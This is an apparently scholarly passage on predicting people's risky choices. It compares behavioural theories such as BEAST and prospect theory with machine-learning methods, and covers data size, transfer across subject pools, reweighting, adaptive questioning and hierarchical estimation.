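In research on risky choice, theories long had an advantage over machine learning because datasets were small. The most successful theory in the choice prediction competitions was BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It values each option by adding the best estimate of its average payout, the mean of a few imagined outcomes and some random noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* describes four ways a simulated person can imagine outcomes: with their true probabilities, as if all were equally likely, only as gains or losses, or pessimistically. For example, a 5% chance of winning 100 is worth 5 on average, but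 someone who imagines all outcomes as equally likely will picture winning half the time.

BEAST simulates thousands of people, each with randomly drawn parameter values, and predicts the share who choose each option. Its developers fitted the ranges of those values to the population, so BEAST allows for differences between people without estimating any one person's parameters.

Bourgin and colleagues trained a neural network on BEAST's predictions before training it on any human data. They generated about 100,000 choice problems in the style of the 2015 competition and trained the network to reproduce BEAST's prediction for each one. They then continued training on real choices in very small steps, so that the network corrected BEAST's mistakes without losing what it had learned from the theory. The table compares errors in predicting the share of people who chose an option.

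| Model | Mean squared error × 100, 2015 competition |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, given only the problem description | 7.39 |
| Random forest, given only the problem description | 6.13 |
| BEAST | 0.99 |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.88 |
| Random forest with features derived from BEAST | 0.87 |
| Ensemble that also used BEAST's predictions | 0.70 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 |

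The ordinary network's predictions were typically off by about 27 percentage points, BEAST's by 10 and the pretrained network's by 7. On the 2018 competition data, the pretrained network had an error of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the winning entry and 0.70 for BEAST.

The smaller differences are less certain. The test results were already public and the team had tried about 20,000 network settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Bourgin and colleagues also found that BEAST's error varied widely between random samples the size of the 2018 dataset, so a result on one such sample could easily be a poor measure of how good a model is.

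### Thirteen thousand problems

To get a more reliable test, the team collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgements by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on 13,006 problems, with about 16 people per problem. They trained the same kind of network on increasing shares of the data, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on BEAST.

| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | How much pretraining reduced the error |
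|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 0.023 (from 0.039 to 0.016) |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 (from 0.00947 to 0.00945) |

Between the first two rows, the data grow 25-fold and the advantage shrinks about 26-fold, as the v/n term predicts. After that it shrinks even faster. The curves do not cross, because further training can remove BEAST's errors from the network. Pretraining greatly reduced the amount of data needed early on. With 4% of the training set, or about 400 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.0138, slightly lower than the 0.0141 of a random forest trained on the whole set.

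Some of the remaining error is noise in the data. If 16 people split evenly between two options, the observed share has a sampling variance of up to 0.25/16, or about 0.016, and less if individuals vary their choices across repetitions. Even a perfect model of average behaviour could therefore have an error of several thousandths on these problems.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues compared theories at different sample sizes, using 9,831 problems in the same format. They kept the structure of each theory but let neural networks learn its functions. For expected utility, for example, a network learned the utility function, and the rest of the formula stayed the same. They trained on about 9,000 problems and tested on the rest.

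Several rankings changed as the data grew. A learned utility function beat every published formula once the model had about a quarter of the data. Cumulative prospect theory predicted better than a simpler form of prospect theory at the scale of earlier experiments, but slightly worse with the full dataset. One difference is that the cumulative version can never prefer an option that is worse in every respect. This restriction would help with little data but reduce accuracy with more if some people do make such choices. Similarly, BEAST beat every other model on small samples but predicted less accurately than an unconstrained network on large ones.

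| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 84.81% |

The mixture of theories has two utility functions and two probability weighting functions. Small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight of each function, and a separate fixed probability applies when one gamble is better in every outcome. The mixture predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. The team developed this better theory by using a large dataset to examine where prospect theory fell short of the network.

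Peterson and colleagues also used the mixture to predict individuals, by adjusting the parameters fitted to everyone's choices to fit each participant's. The average squared error on that participant's held-out choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted in the same way. Both models started from the population's data, so the 8% difference reflects their form. The result also means that a model too complex to fit to one person from scratch can still be useful for predicting that person's choices.

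A similar reversal has occurred in strategic games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), a deep network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games predicted choices more accurately than the leading theories. But results from one large dataset may not carry over to others, and *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines this problem for models trained on choices13k.

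### A theory's prediction as an input

BEAST-GB, which won the 2018 competition's track on average behaviour, combines theory with machine learning. It first runs BEAST on each problem and records the predicted share. It also calculates 13 features from the psychological mechanisms in BEAST, such as sensitivity to average payouts and to the chance of regret. It then gives the predicted share, these features and the description of the problem to a gradient-boosting program, 38 inputs in all. If BEAST's predictions are too high for one kind of problem, a tree can separate those problems from the rest and lower their predictions.

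The program trained on 210 problems and predicted choices in 60 new ones. Plonsky and colleagues express accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose choices an analyst would have to average to predict the next person better than the model does. This number was 23.7 for BEAST-GB, 22.7 for the best entry with no machine learning (a variant of BEAST), and 15.2 for the only entry with no behavioural theory. The similar crossing point calculated above for prospect theory on the Zurich lotteries was about 30 people.

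BEAST-GB's lead over the entry without theory was statistically significant, but its leads over the variant of BEAST and 13 other entries were not. The competition is therefore much stronger evidence for using a theory when data are few than for adding machine learning to that theory. BEAST-GB's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the machine learning mostly made small corrections.

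After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues tested how much the choice of theory matters. They gave a random forest the predictions of different theories for the problems where participants knew the probabilities and had not yet received feedback.

| Theory | Error on its own | Error as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with random choice | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
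| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without random choice | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

In decision by sampling, people judge an amount by comparing it with others in memory. In the priority heuristic, they compare the options one feature at a time. The forest improved the predictions of every theory, but 182 training problems were too few for it to correct the weak ones fully. Even after correction, the priority heuristic's error was almost four times that of BEAST alone. BEAST did this well even though its parameters also had to fit choices made after feedback and problems with unknown probabilities, while the researchers fitted the other theories only to the kind of problem being predicted.

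Including theory still helped on larger datasets. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested BEAST-GB on two such datasets, and it predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices in experimental contexts absent from its training data better than direct empirical generalisation did, which presumably means using the choices observed in one context to predict those in another.

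This is consistent with BEAST predicting less accurately than an unconstrained network in the 2021 study. A misspecified theory used alone stays misspecified however much data is collected. When its prediction is one input among many, the learning algorithm can correct it where the data show it is wrong and rely on it elsewhere. But these results all concern average behaviour, not the choices of particular people.

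Researchers have also applied the pretraining approach to language models. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes training models on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST before fine-tuning them on a small set of real choices between lotteries described in words.

### Black-box learners that need few data

TabPFN is a black-box learner that can work with small datasets, on which ordinary networks do poorly. Its developers trained it on a large number of synthetic tables, so it has already learned how inputs and outputs tend to be related. The analyst supplies a small table of examples as context, and TabPFN predicts new rows without changing its weights. Its training data was not specific to human decisions, unlike the synthetic data that Bourgin and colleagues used for pretraining, which came from a theory of choice.

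In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg and colleagues used their restrictiveness test for black-box learners to measure how quickly different methods learn. They ran it with 50, 100 and 200 sample lotteries from each of 100 imaginary rules. Scores are again errors relative to those of the average-payout rule, so 0 is perfect. AutoML is a program that chooses and tunes conventional machine-learning models. The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a prediction program either in one attempt or after running code on the data for up to 20 rounds.

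| Method | 50 lotteries | 100 lotteries | 200 lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| AutoML | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.039 |
| TabPFN | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Language model, one attempt | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Language model that runs code | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.016 |

AutoML follows the pattern of the stylised example. It predicts as well as prospect theory with 50 lotteries and much better with 100, while the theory hardly improves because nearly all its error is misspecification. TabPFN predicts much better than prospect theory even with 50 lotteries, so a black-box learner does not always need large samples. But the imaginary rules need only be minimally plausible, and many look nothing like human behaviour. Prospect theory's misspecification is much larger on these rules than on real people.

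The test on real people used 25 of the Zurich lotteries. Each method received only the mean answer to each lottery, 25 rows of data in all, and predicted individual answers that were not included in those means. Prospect theory achieved 97.6% of TabPFN's improvement over the average-payout rule, more than AutoML (92.2%) or AIDE (74.2%), a language-model system that searches through machine-learning scripts. Gaussian-process regression, which fits a smooth surface through the data, matched TabPFN at 100.2% without any pretraining, so pretraining was not essential.

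The language model that ran code achieved 98.9%, partly by using theory itself. It chose a model with a utility function and a probability weighting function in all ten fits to the real data, compared with only 10% of cases in the simulations. It may also have seen these public data during training. With only one attempt, the language model was about as accurate on the real answers, at 98.8%, but its scores in the simulations got worse as the samples grew. At 100 lotteries, only 36 of its 100 programs estimated their parameters from the full sample. Some used a subset, and others used fixed numbers that were not estimated from the data.

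Pretraining is also less effective when a problem has many inputs. In a second set of simulations, the models predicted the market shares of 24 products from each product's price and two other characteristics. When trained on 50 markets, TabPFN had a relative error of 0.161, worse than the 0.142 of mixed logit, a standard economic model of demand. With 100 markets, TabPFN's error fell to 0.046, while mixed logit's barely changed, at 0.140. TabPFN needed more examples here probably because each market has 72 inputs, compared with three for a lottery.

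None of these tests shows how well TabPFN would predict one person's choices. The simulated valuations contain no noise, and each of the 25 Zurich means averages about 160 answers, so it is far less noisy than a single answer. The held-out answers also come from the same 25 lotteries as the means. A direct test would use 15 of one participant's answers to predict the other ten, once with TabPFN and once with prospect theory. TabPFN predicts average behaviour only slightly better than prospect theory, so a modest increase in TabPFN's estimation variance could make it the less accurate of the two.

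## What happens when the observations are unrepresentative

The calculations so far have assumed that the recorded choices resemble the ones the analyst wants to predict, but often they don't. A bank may know how a customer invested $500 and want to predict what they will do with an inheritance of $500,000. In that situation, answers to a few well-chosen questions can be more useful than a long record of past choices.

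### How a record can mislead

Observations can be unrepresentative in the choice problems they cover or in the people they come from. A person may have faced only even chances, for example, when the analyst wants to predict their response to a long shot, or a machine learning model trained on university students may be used to predict a pensioner's choices. An own-history model avoids the second difficulty because all its data come from the target person, but that person may have changed since making the recorded choices.

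The record may also contain only the options that somebody decided to offer. Suppose a shop sends coffee coupons only to its frequent customers, who buy coffee on 20% of their visits with or without a coupon. Its other customers buy coffee on 2% of their visits, but would buy it on 6% if they had a coupon. In the shop's data, customers with coupons buy coffee ten times as often as those without, even though the coupons had no effect on their purchases. Sending coupons to the other customers would have tripled how often they bought coffee.

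Statisticians distinguish two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the mix of problems changes but people would still answer each problem the same way. In model shift, the answers to the same problem change because the people are different or have changed. A theory of choice can help with covariate shift because it relates one problem to another, but it helps much less with model shift.

### A person who has only faced 50% chances

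The person in the earlier example values a 50% chance of 100 at 36. Suppose every lottery they have valued offered a 50% chance of a prize and otherwise nothing, and the analyst wants to predict how they will value a 10% chance of 100. The person would actually value it at 14.

| Predictor | Predicted value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 36 | 22 |
| Power utility, α = 0.68 | 3.4 | 10.6 |
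| Average payout | 10 | 4 |

A tree can split only on features that vary in its training data. The chance of winning never varied, so the tree cannot use it and predicts 36 again. Power utility comes closer than the tree but does worse than the average-payout rule. In the fitted model, the person's caution about the 50% chance comes from the curvature of their utility, so the model predicts even greater caution about the 10% chance, although this person overvalues long shots.

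Cumulative prospect theory can describe both answers. For a lottery that pays z or nothing, it gives

CE = z · w(p)^(1/α)

In the first weighting function given earlier, γ cancels out at p = 0.5 because p and 1 − p are equal, leaving w(0.5) = δ/(δ + 1). Answers about 50% chances therefore contain no information about γ, however many there are and whatever the prizes. Suppose α = 1 and δ = 0.5625, values that fit the answer of 36 exactly. The predicted value of the 10% chance is then about 6 if γ = 1, 14 if γ = 0.56 and 27 if γ = 0.2. All three values of γ fit the person's record equally well. Without a theory, the record implies only that the 10% chance is worth at most 36, provided that the person never prefers worse odds.

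The analyst could take γ from earlier studies. A value of 0.5 would give a prediction of about 16. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) measures how useful such borrowed values are. The test uses lotteries over gains, taken from the experiments that produced the Zurich data. Einsiedler drew a theory's parameters at random from a distribution based on a meta-analysis of earlier estimates, instead of fitting them to the participants' answers.

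Prospect theory with borrowed parameters kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. Expected utility kept 85%, though its fitted completeness was much lower, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%. These figures average the errors of many random draws. With squared error, averaging the predictions first would do at least as well, so 66% is a cautious estimate of the share prospect theory can keep with parameters from the literature. The borrowed parameters worked less well for losses than for gains.

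### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A longer record reduces only one of the three parts of a prediction's error described in the previous section, the estimation variance, v/n. The misspecification, B, depends on which problems the analyst is predicting. For the tree in the example, it is zero on the 50% chance of 100 and 22² = 484 on the 10% chance. If the noise in each answer has a variance of 60, collecting a hundred answers to the first problem instead of one reduces the estimation variance from 60 to 0.6, but the misspecification on the second problem is still 484.

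A medical example shows how large the remaining uncertainty can be. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models at each of several sample sizes to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. The models differed in method, in how the team defined the measurements and filled in missing ones, in which of three hospitals the training data represented, and in the random sample of training patients. The table gives the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's estimates, averaged over patients.

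| What varies between models | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Everything | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Larger samples nearly eliminated the differences between models caused by sampling but barely reduced the other differences. Even with 10,000 training patients, on average 11% of the models would have led to a different decision about a patient than the majority. The training patients were synthetic, generated from real records, because no hospital had that many real patients.

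If the person has changed, a longer record can make predictions worse. Suppose each answer has a noise variance of 60, and the person's underlying valuation moves by a random step with a variance of 1 between answers. An analyst who predicts the next answer from the average of the last n has an error of

60 + 60/n + (n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

The last term is the effect of the drift, and it grows with n. The error is about 74 with five answers, falls to 69 with 13 and rises to 94 with 100. The analyst should therefore give old answers less weight or drop them, which leaves fewer observations and makes a theory more useful. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in option prices, where pretraining a neural network on an economic model helped especially in small samples and unstable markets. However, market prices may behave differently from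 one person's choices.

### Transfer between subject pools

Andrews and colleagues tested how well models predict when the training data come from a different source. They collected certainty equivalents for two-prize lotteries from 44 subject pools in 14 papers. The samples ranged from 72 to 8,906 answers, and 30 of them came from a single study of 30 countries. They compared expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with a random forest and kernel regression, a method that predicts from the answers to similar lotteries.

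When the training and test answers came from the same pool, both black-box methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but their lead was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

The researchers then trained each model on one pool and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. To summarise the results, they gave each model a forecast interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its errors. If a new pool comes from the same process as the 44, the error of a model carried over to it will fall inside the interval with a probability of at least

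(2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1) = 0.9 × 43/45 = 0.86

Here τ = 0.95 is the upper percentile, n is the number of pools, and r = 1 is the number of pools the model trains on. The second factor allows for the chance that the new pool is unlike the others.

| Model | Typical error in dollars | Error relative to the same model fitted to the target pool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
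| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends are similar, but the upper ends for the black boxes are about twice as high in dollars. The random forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two were nearly equal. In the worst pair, however, the random forest's error was almost 33 times prospect theory's. Prospect theory's main advantage was therefore that it rarely made extremely bad predictions.

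#### Overfitting or extrapolation

Overfitting to one group of people, by learning quirks that other groups don't share, doesn't seem to be the main reason the black boxes transferred badly. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country data, which Nagata also used. Students in 29 of the countries valued the same 28 lotteries, and students in the other country valued 24 of them. If overfitting to people were the main problem, the black boxes should have transferred badly here too, but the intervals for all the models' errors in dollars were indistinguishable.

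The team then combined the countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as a separate sample, so that the samples had the same people but different lotteries. The economic models did much better than the black boxes. A forest trained on one lottery can only predict a single number, like the tree that keeps predicting 36, but the economic models still did better when the researchers trained on three or five lotteries.

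The black boxes therefore did worse mainly because they extrapolate badly to new lotteries. To test this explanation further, the researchers predicted the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's for each pair of pools, using only information about the lotteries and not how people valued them. The results support the explanation, because these predictions had 70% less squared error than predicting the same ratio for every pair. In three pools, the lotteries all had the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities. A simple tree predicted that a forest trained on one of these pools would have 5.5 times the error of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other pools.

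An analyst can make this check before predicting anything, because it requires only the list of past problems. Ordinary cross-validation is less useful, since its test problems come from the same narrow set as the training problems. When the team tuned the black boxes this way within the training pool, the models transferred worse than they did with default settings.

Almost half of the 1,892 pairs (870) come from within the 30-country study, where the lotteries are nearly identical and the models perform equally well. The intervals in the table therefore mix easy and hard transfers, and their width depends on which studies the team found. When the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as one sample, the black boxes still transferred worse. Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the gap, so varied training data can partly substitute for a theory.

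All these models give the same prediction to everyone in a pool, so the study does not directly test predictions about individuals. But the same reasoning applies to a model fitted to one person's own history, which is often trained on even less varied problems.

An interpretable model doesn't guarantee good predictions in new settings either. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) fitted interpretable behavioural models to language models' choices in several economic decision problems, then used them to predict choices in another. Across seven problems, these predictions were substantially worse than those of a model trained on the target problem. People may be more consistent across settings than language models, however.

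### Different behaviour on the same kind of problem

The main difficulty with choices13k, the large set of online choices described in the previous section, was the people who took part. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* tested whether networks trained on choices13k could predict choices made in the laboratory, and whether networks trained on laboratory choices could predict those in choices13k. The laboratory data came from the 2015 choice prediction competition and had gambles in the same format. The table gives the networks' errors in predicting the share of people who chose an option in the test problems. Both networks were pretrained on BEAST's predictions.

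| Model | Mean squared error × 100, laboratory | Mean squared error × 100, choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory data | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network, laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network, choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Laboratory network with added decision noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

The choices13k network had far more training data than the laboratory network, but its error on the laboratory problems was more than twice as large. BEAST's error was also much higher on the online data than on the laboratory data, so basing a model on a theory of choice did not prevent the problem.

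To find the cause, the researchers compared the two networks' predictions for the same gambles. The predictions differed most when one option was clearly better than the other. For example, one option offers a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96, while the other offers a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. The first is better because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. On problems like this, the share of laboratory participants who took the better option was usually between 84% and 100%, compared with 62% to 97% for the online workers.

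The team suspected that the online choices were noisier. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions. A fraction g of people guess at random, and everyone else chooses less consistently:

P′ = g/2 + (1 − g) · P^f / (P^f + (1 − P)^f)

P is the laboratory network's prediction, and an f below 1 pulls it toward 50%. The best estimates were g = 0.28 and f = 0.62. If the network predicts that 95% of people will take an option in the laboratory, the adjusted prediction for online workers is about 76%. On choices13k, the adjustment cut the laboratory network's error from 2.77 to 1.53, which removed most of the gap between it and the network trained on choices13k, whose error was 1.00. The team estimated g and f from choices13k, so this is not a pure test of transfer, but two parameters could hardly store the answers to thousands of problems.

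The noise explanation is convincing for the averages, but it is less certain that 28% of the workers were guessing. The data contain only the share of people who chose each option, and a few people guessing can produce nearly the same shares as everyone being somewhat careless. The difference matters for predicting individuals. In the example above, a worker who guesses would take the better option half the time and one who doesn't would take it 86% of the time, so 76% is a poor prediction for both.

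The two experiments also differed in length and pay. Laboratory participants made 25 choices in each of 30 problems and earned about 45 shekels on average. Online workers made ten choices in each of 20 problems for $0.75 plus a bonus. The laboratory is not necessarily the better standard, because online workers have sometimes done better than laboratory participants on tests of attention. Constantin Rothkopf, one of the researchers, cautions in TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024) that a network's success on one dataset may not carry over to other gambles or to everyday decisions.

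### Reweighting the record

If the record contains some problems like the ones the analyst wants to predict, but too few, the analyst can give them more weight:

weight of x = share of x among the problems to predict / share of x in the record

Suppose a person has valued 90 lotteries with a 50% chance of winning and ten with a 10% chance, and the analyst expects to predict equal numbers of each. Each lottery in the first group gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each in the second gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average error on the record then estimates the error on the new mix. Smith and colleagues used the same weighting method to evaluate supermarket coupons.

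The cost is that the estimate relies heavily on a few answers. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the example, the effective sample size is 36, so the 100 answers are about as informative as 36 from the right mix. If the record had contained only one lottery with a 10% chance, it would have been about 4. If the record had contained none, the formula would require dividing by zero. Reweighting cannot help with the person who has only faced 50% chances, because the record contains no relevant answers to reweight.

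Reweighting also leaves the model's formula unchanged. Power utility fits this person's value of 36 for the 50% chance with α = 0.68 and their value of 14 for the 10% chance with α = 1.17, so no single α fits both. Giving more weight to the 10% lotteries moves α toward 1.17, which improves predictions for those lotteries but worsens predictions for the 50% lotteries.

An analyst can reweight people in a similar way, for example by giving older participants more weight when predicting pensioners' choices. This works only if the analyst has measured the characteristics that matter. If the older participants in an online experiment are unusually confident with computers, and this affects how they choose, weighting by age will not correct for it.

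Andrews and colleagues apply the idea to whole samples. Their forecast intervals assume that the new pool comes from the same process as the old ones, which may be false if researchers choose where to run experiments. They cite a series of energy-saving experiments in which the choice of sites was related to the size of the effect. If the analyst knows how much more likely each kind of sample is in the target setting, the errors can be weighted accordingly. If the analyst knows only that this ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ, the worst-case upper limit on the error holds with a probability of at least

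τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²)

| Γ | Guaranteed probability with 44 pools and τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 28% |

The upper limit also rises with Γ, so the guarantee becomes weaker and less precise. The comparison between models was more robust. When each model was given the weights that were worst for it, prospect theory's limit was never higher than the random forest's from the median upwards, whatever the value of Γ. But for errors in dollars, prospect theory had the lower limit under every possible set of weights only from about the 95th percentile upwards.

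### Choosing informative questions

If the analyst can still question the person, new answers can fill gaps that reweighting cannot. In adaptive questioning, the analyst starts with a set of plausible parameter values and uses each one to predict the person's answer to every available question. The analyst then asks the question whose predicted answers differ most relative to the noise, discards or downweights the values that fit the reply badly, and repeats.

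For the person who values the 50% chance at 36, the main uncertainty is about γ. The table again uses α = 1 and δ = 0.5625.

| Chance of winning 100 | Value if γ = 0.2 | Value if γ = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| 25% | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| 50% | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 90% | 47 | 84 | 37 |

Another question about a 50% chance would be useless for estimating γ. If all answers are equally noisy, the best question in the table is about the 90% chance, even though the analyst wants to predict the value of the 10% chance. But this is true only if one formula describes both ends of the probability scale. Asking about the 10% chance gives a less precise estimate of γ, but it measures the target value directly and remains useful if the formula is wrong. An analyst who doubts the theory should therefore ask some questions close to the target problem, even when others would be more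 informative under the theory.

Adaptive questioning also produces an unrepresentative record. With two-option choices, the most informative questions tend to be those where the person is nearly indifferent. Those choices are the hardest to predict, so a model's accuracy on them will usually understate its accuracy on ordinary choices. To measure the latter, the analyst needs a separate set of questions drawn at random from the problems of interest.

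New questions cannot recreate a past situation, and many real decisions are too large or too rare to reproduce in an experiment. A bank can ask a customer what they would do with $500,000, but they may do something different if they actually inherit the money.

### Declining to predict

An analyst who can neither reweight the record nor ask another question can only decline to predict. One rule is to decline whenever the predictions of plausible models differ by more than the error the decision allows. For the 10% chance of 100, predictions from the models considered here range from 3.4 to 36, so an analyst who needs an answer accurate to within 5 should decline.

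This rule fails if the models have the same gap in their data. If a random forest is trained only on 50% chances of 100, all of its hundreds of trees will predict about 36 for a 10% chance of 100, and their agreement would make the prediction look more reliable than it is. The analyst should also check whether the new problem lies within the range of the past ones, and compare models that extrapolate in different ways.

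Barreñada and colleagues suggest that doctors could start by requiring an effective sample size of at least ten patients for each prediction. They acknowledge that this threshold addresses only the uncertainty from limited data, which was the smaller part of the total uncertainty in their study. A patient can resemble hundreds of others in the training data and still get very different estimates from models trained at different hospitals.

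Making no prediction also has a drawback, because someone usually still has to make the decision. A model that predicts only the easy cases will have high accuracy, but the people it leaves out may be those for whom a prediction would have been most useful. A fair evaluation should report how often the model makes no prediction and include the results of whatever the analyst does instead, such as using the average payout or asking an expert.

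## Combining a person's data with the population's

An analyst who has a short record of one person's choices and a long record of other people's can combine them through partial pooling. This method lies between no pooling, which fits each person's parameters only to that person's choices, and complete pooling, which gives everyone the same parameters. Partial pooling estimates each person's parameters from their own choices but pulls them toward the population's, more strongly when the person has made few choices. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage.

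### The weight on a person's own choices

Suppose the analyst wants to estimate a person's risk parameter, α. Across the population, α has a standard deviation of t. Each of the person's choices gives a noisy estimate of their α, with a random error whose standard deviation is s. The average of n such estimates has an error variance of s²/n. The population mean, used as a guess for this person, has an error variance of t². If the analyst puts a weight of w on the person's own average and 1 − w on the population mean, the error variance is

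w²·s²/n + (1 − w)²·t²

This is smallest when w·s²/n = (1 − w)·t², which gives

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

The table uses t = 0.2 and s = 0.6.

| Choices | Weight on own average | Error, own average only | Error, population mean only | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

Suppose the population mean of α is 0.7. If a person's first choice implies an α of 0.9, the estimate for that person is 0.72. If the average over nine choices is 0.9, the estimate is 0.8. Partial pooling helps most at nine choices, where the person's own data and the population mean are equally accurate and combining them halves the error.

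The errors in the table are for estimates of α. Errors in predicting the person's next answer are 0.36 higher because that answer is noisy. After nine choices, partial pooling therefore reduces the prediction error only from 0.40 to 0.38, and a test on held-out choices could easily miss a difference that small.

The benefit is larger when people differ more. In the earlier example, steady differences between people had a variance of 40 and the noise had a variance of 60. Predicting from a single past answer was worse than ignoring the person, which gave an error of 100. Partial pooling gives that one answer a weight of 0.4 and reduces the error to 84.

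The analyst has to estimate t from data. The spread of people's observed averages overstates t because it includes noise. If averages over nine choices have a variance of 0.08 across people, and the noise in a single choice has a variance of 0.36, then noise accounts for 0.36/9 = 0.04 of the 0.08, which leaves 0.04 for t².

### Borrowing from the wrong population

The formula applies only if the person belongs to the population used to calculate the mean. Suppose the training participants were students with an average α of 1.1, and the person comes from an older group with an average of 0.7. The analyst then pulls the estimate toward a mean that is 0.4 too high, which adds (1 − w)² × 0.4² to the error. After nine choices, this is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, so the error of partial pooling rises from 0.02 to 0.06, compared with 0.04 when using the person's own choices alone.

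If the mean is off by d, partial pooling still beats the person's own data as long as

d² < t² + s²/n

In this example, with a single choice, using even the wrong mean reduces the error from 0.36 to 0.17. With three choices, the error is the same with or without it. With 36 choices, using it raises the error slightly, from 0.010 to 0.014.

Getting the spread wrong can also make predictions worse, even when the mean is correct. If t is really 0.4 but the analyst uses 0.2, nine choices get a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The error is then 0.05, again larger than the error from using the person's own data alone.

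An analyst who suspects that the training participants are unrepresentative can use a larger t. Adding the possible error in the mean to the spread gives t² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, which raises the weight at nine choices to 0.83. The error falls from 0.06 to 0.033, slightly lower than the error without pooling.

### Hierarchical estimation of risk parameters

The parameters of prospect theory are not averages of a person's answers, so the analyst can't apply the formula to them directly. A hierarchical model does the same job through the likelihood. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a population distribution, and it uses everyone's choices to estimate that distribution. The estimate for one person then maximises

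ln(likelihood of the person's choices) + ln(population density at those parameter values)

Each new choice adds to the first term but not the second, so the population's influence fades as the person's record grows. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) describes this procedure for people who each made 91 choices between lotteries, then uses the fitted parameters to predict their choices in a second session. Bayesian versions estimate a range of plausible parameter values for each person instead of a single best one.

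According to *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Murphy and ten Brincke, 2018), the population distribution helps by favouring the more common parameter values when several fit a person's choices about equally well. In the earlier example with a constant error rate, every α between 0.58 and 0.76 fit equally well. If the population distribution peaks at 0.7, the hierarchical estimate is 0.7, and if it peaks at 0.9, the estimate is 0.76, the closest value in that range. Murphy and ten Brincke found that their method made individual estimates significantly more reliable than other common methods did.

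A hierarchical model also relies on other people's data more for some parameters than for others. A person who has only faced 50% chances provides no information about γ, the curvature of the probability weighting, so their estimated γ comes entirely from other people. Their α or δ can still depend mostly on their own answers. The model can then predict their choices for a 10% chance, but its accuracy depends on how close their γ is to the population's.

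Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers tested a Bayesian version in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011). They simulated people with known parameters, and the hierarchical method recovered those parameters somewhat more accurately than separate fits did. However, according to a later study, everyone in the simulation had the same parameters. This is the easiest case for shrinkage, because when people don't differ, pulling their estimates together can only help.

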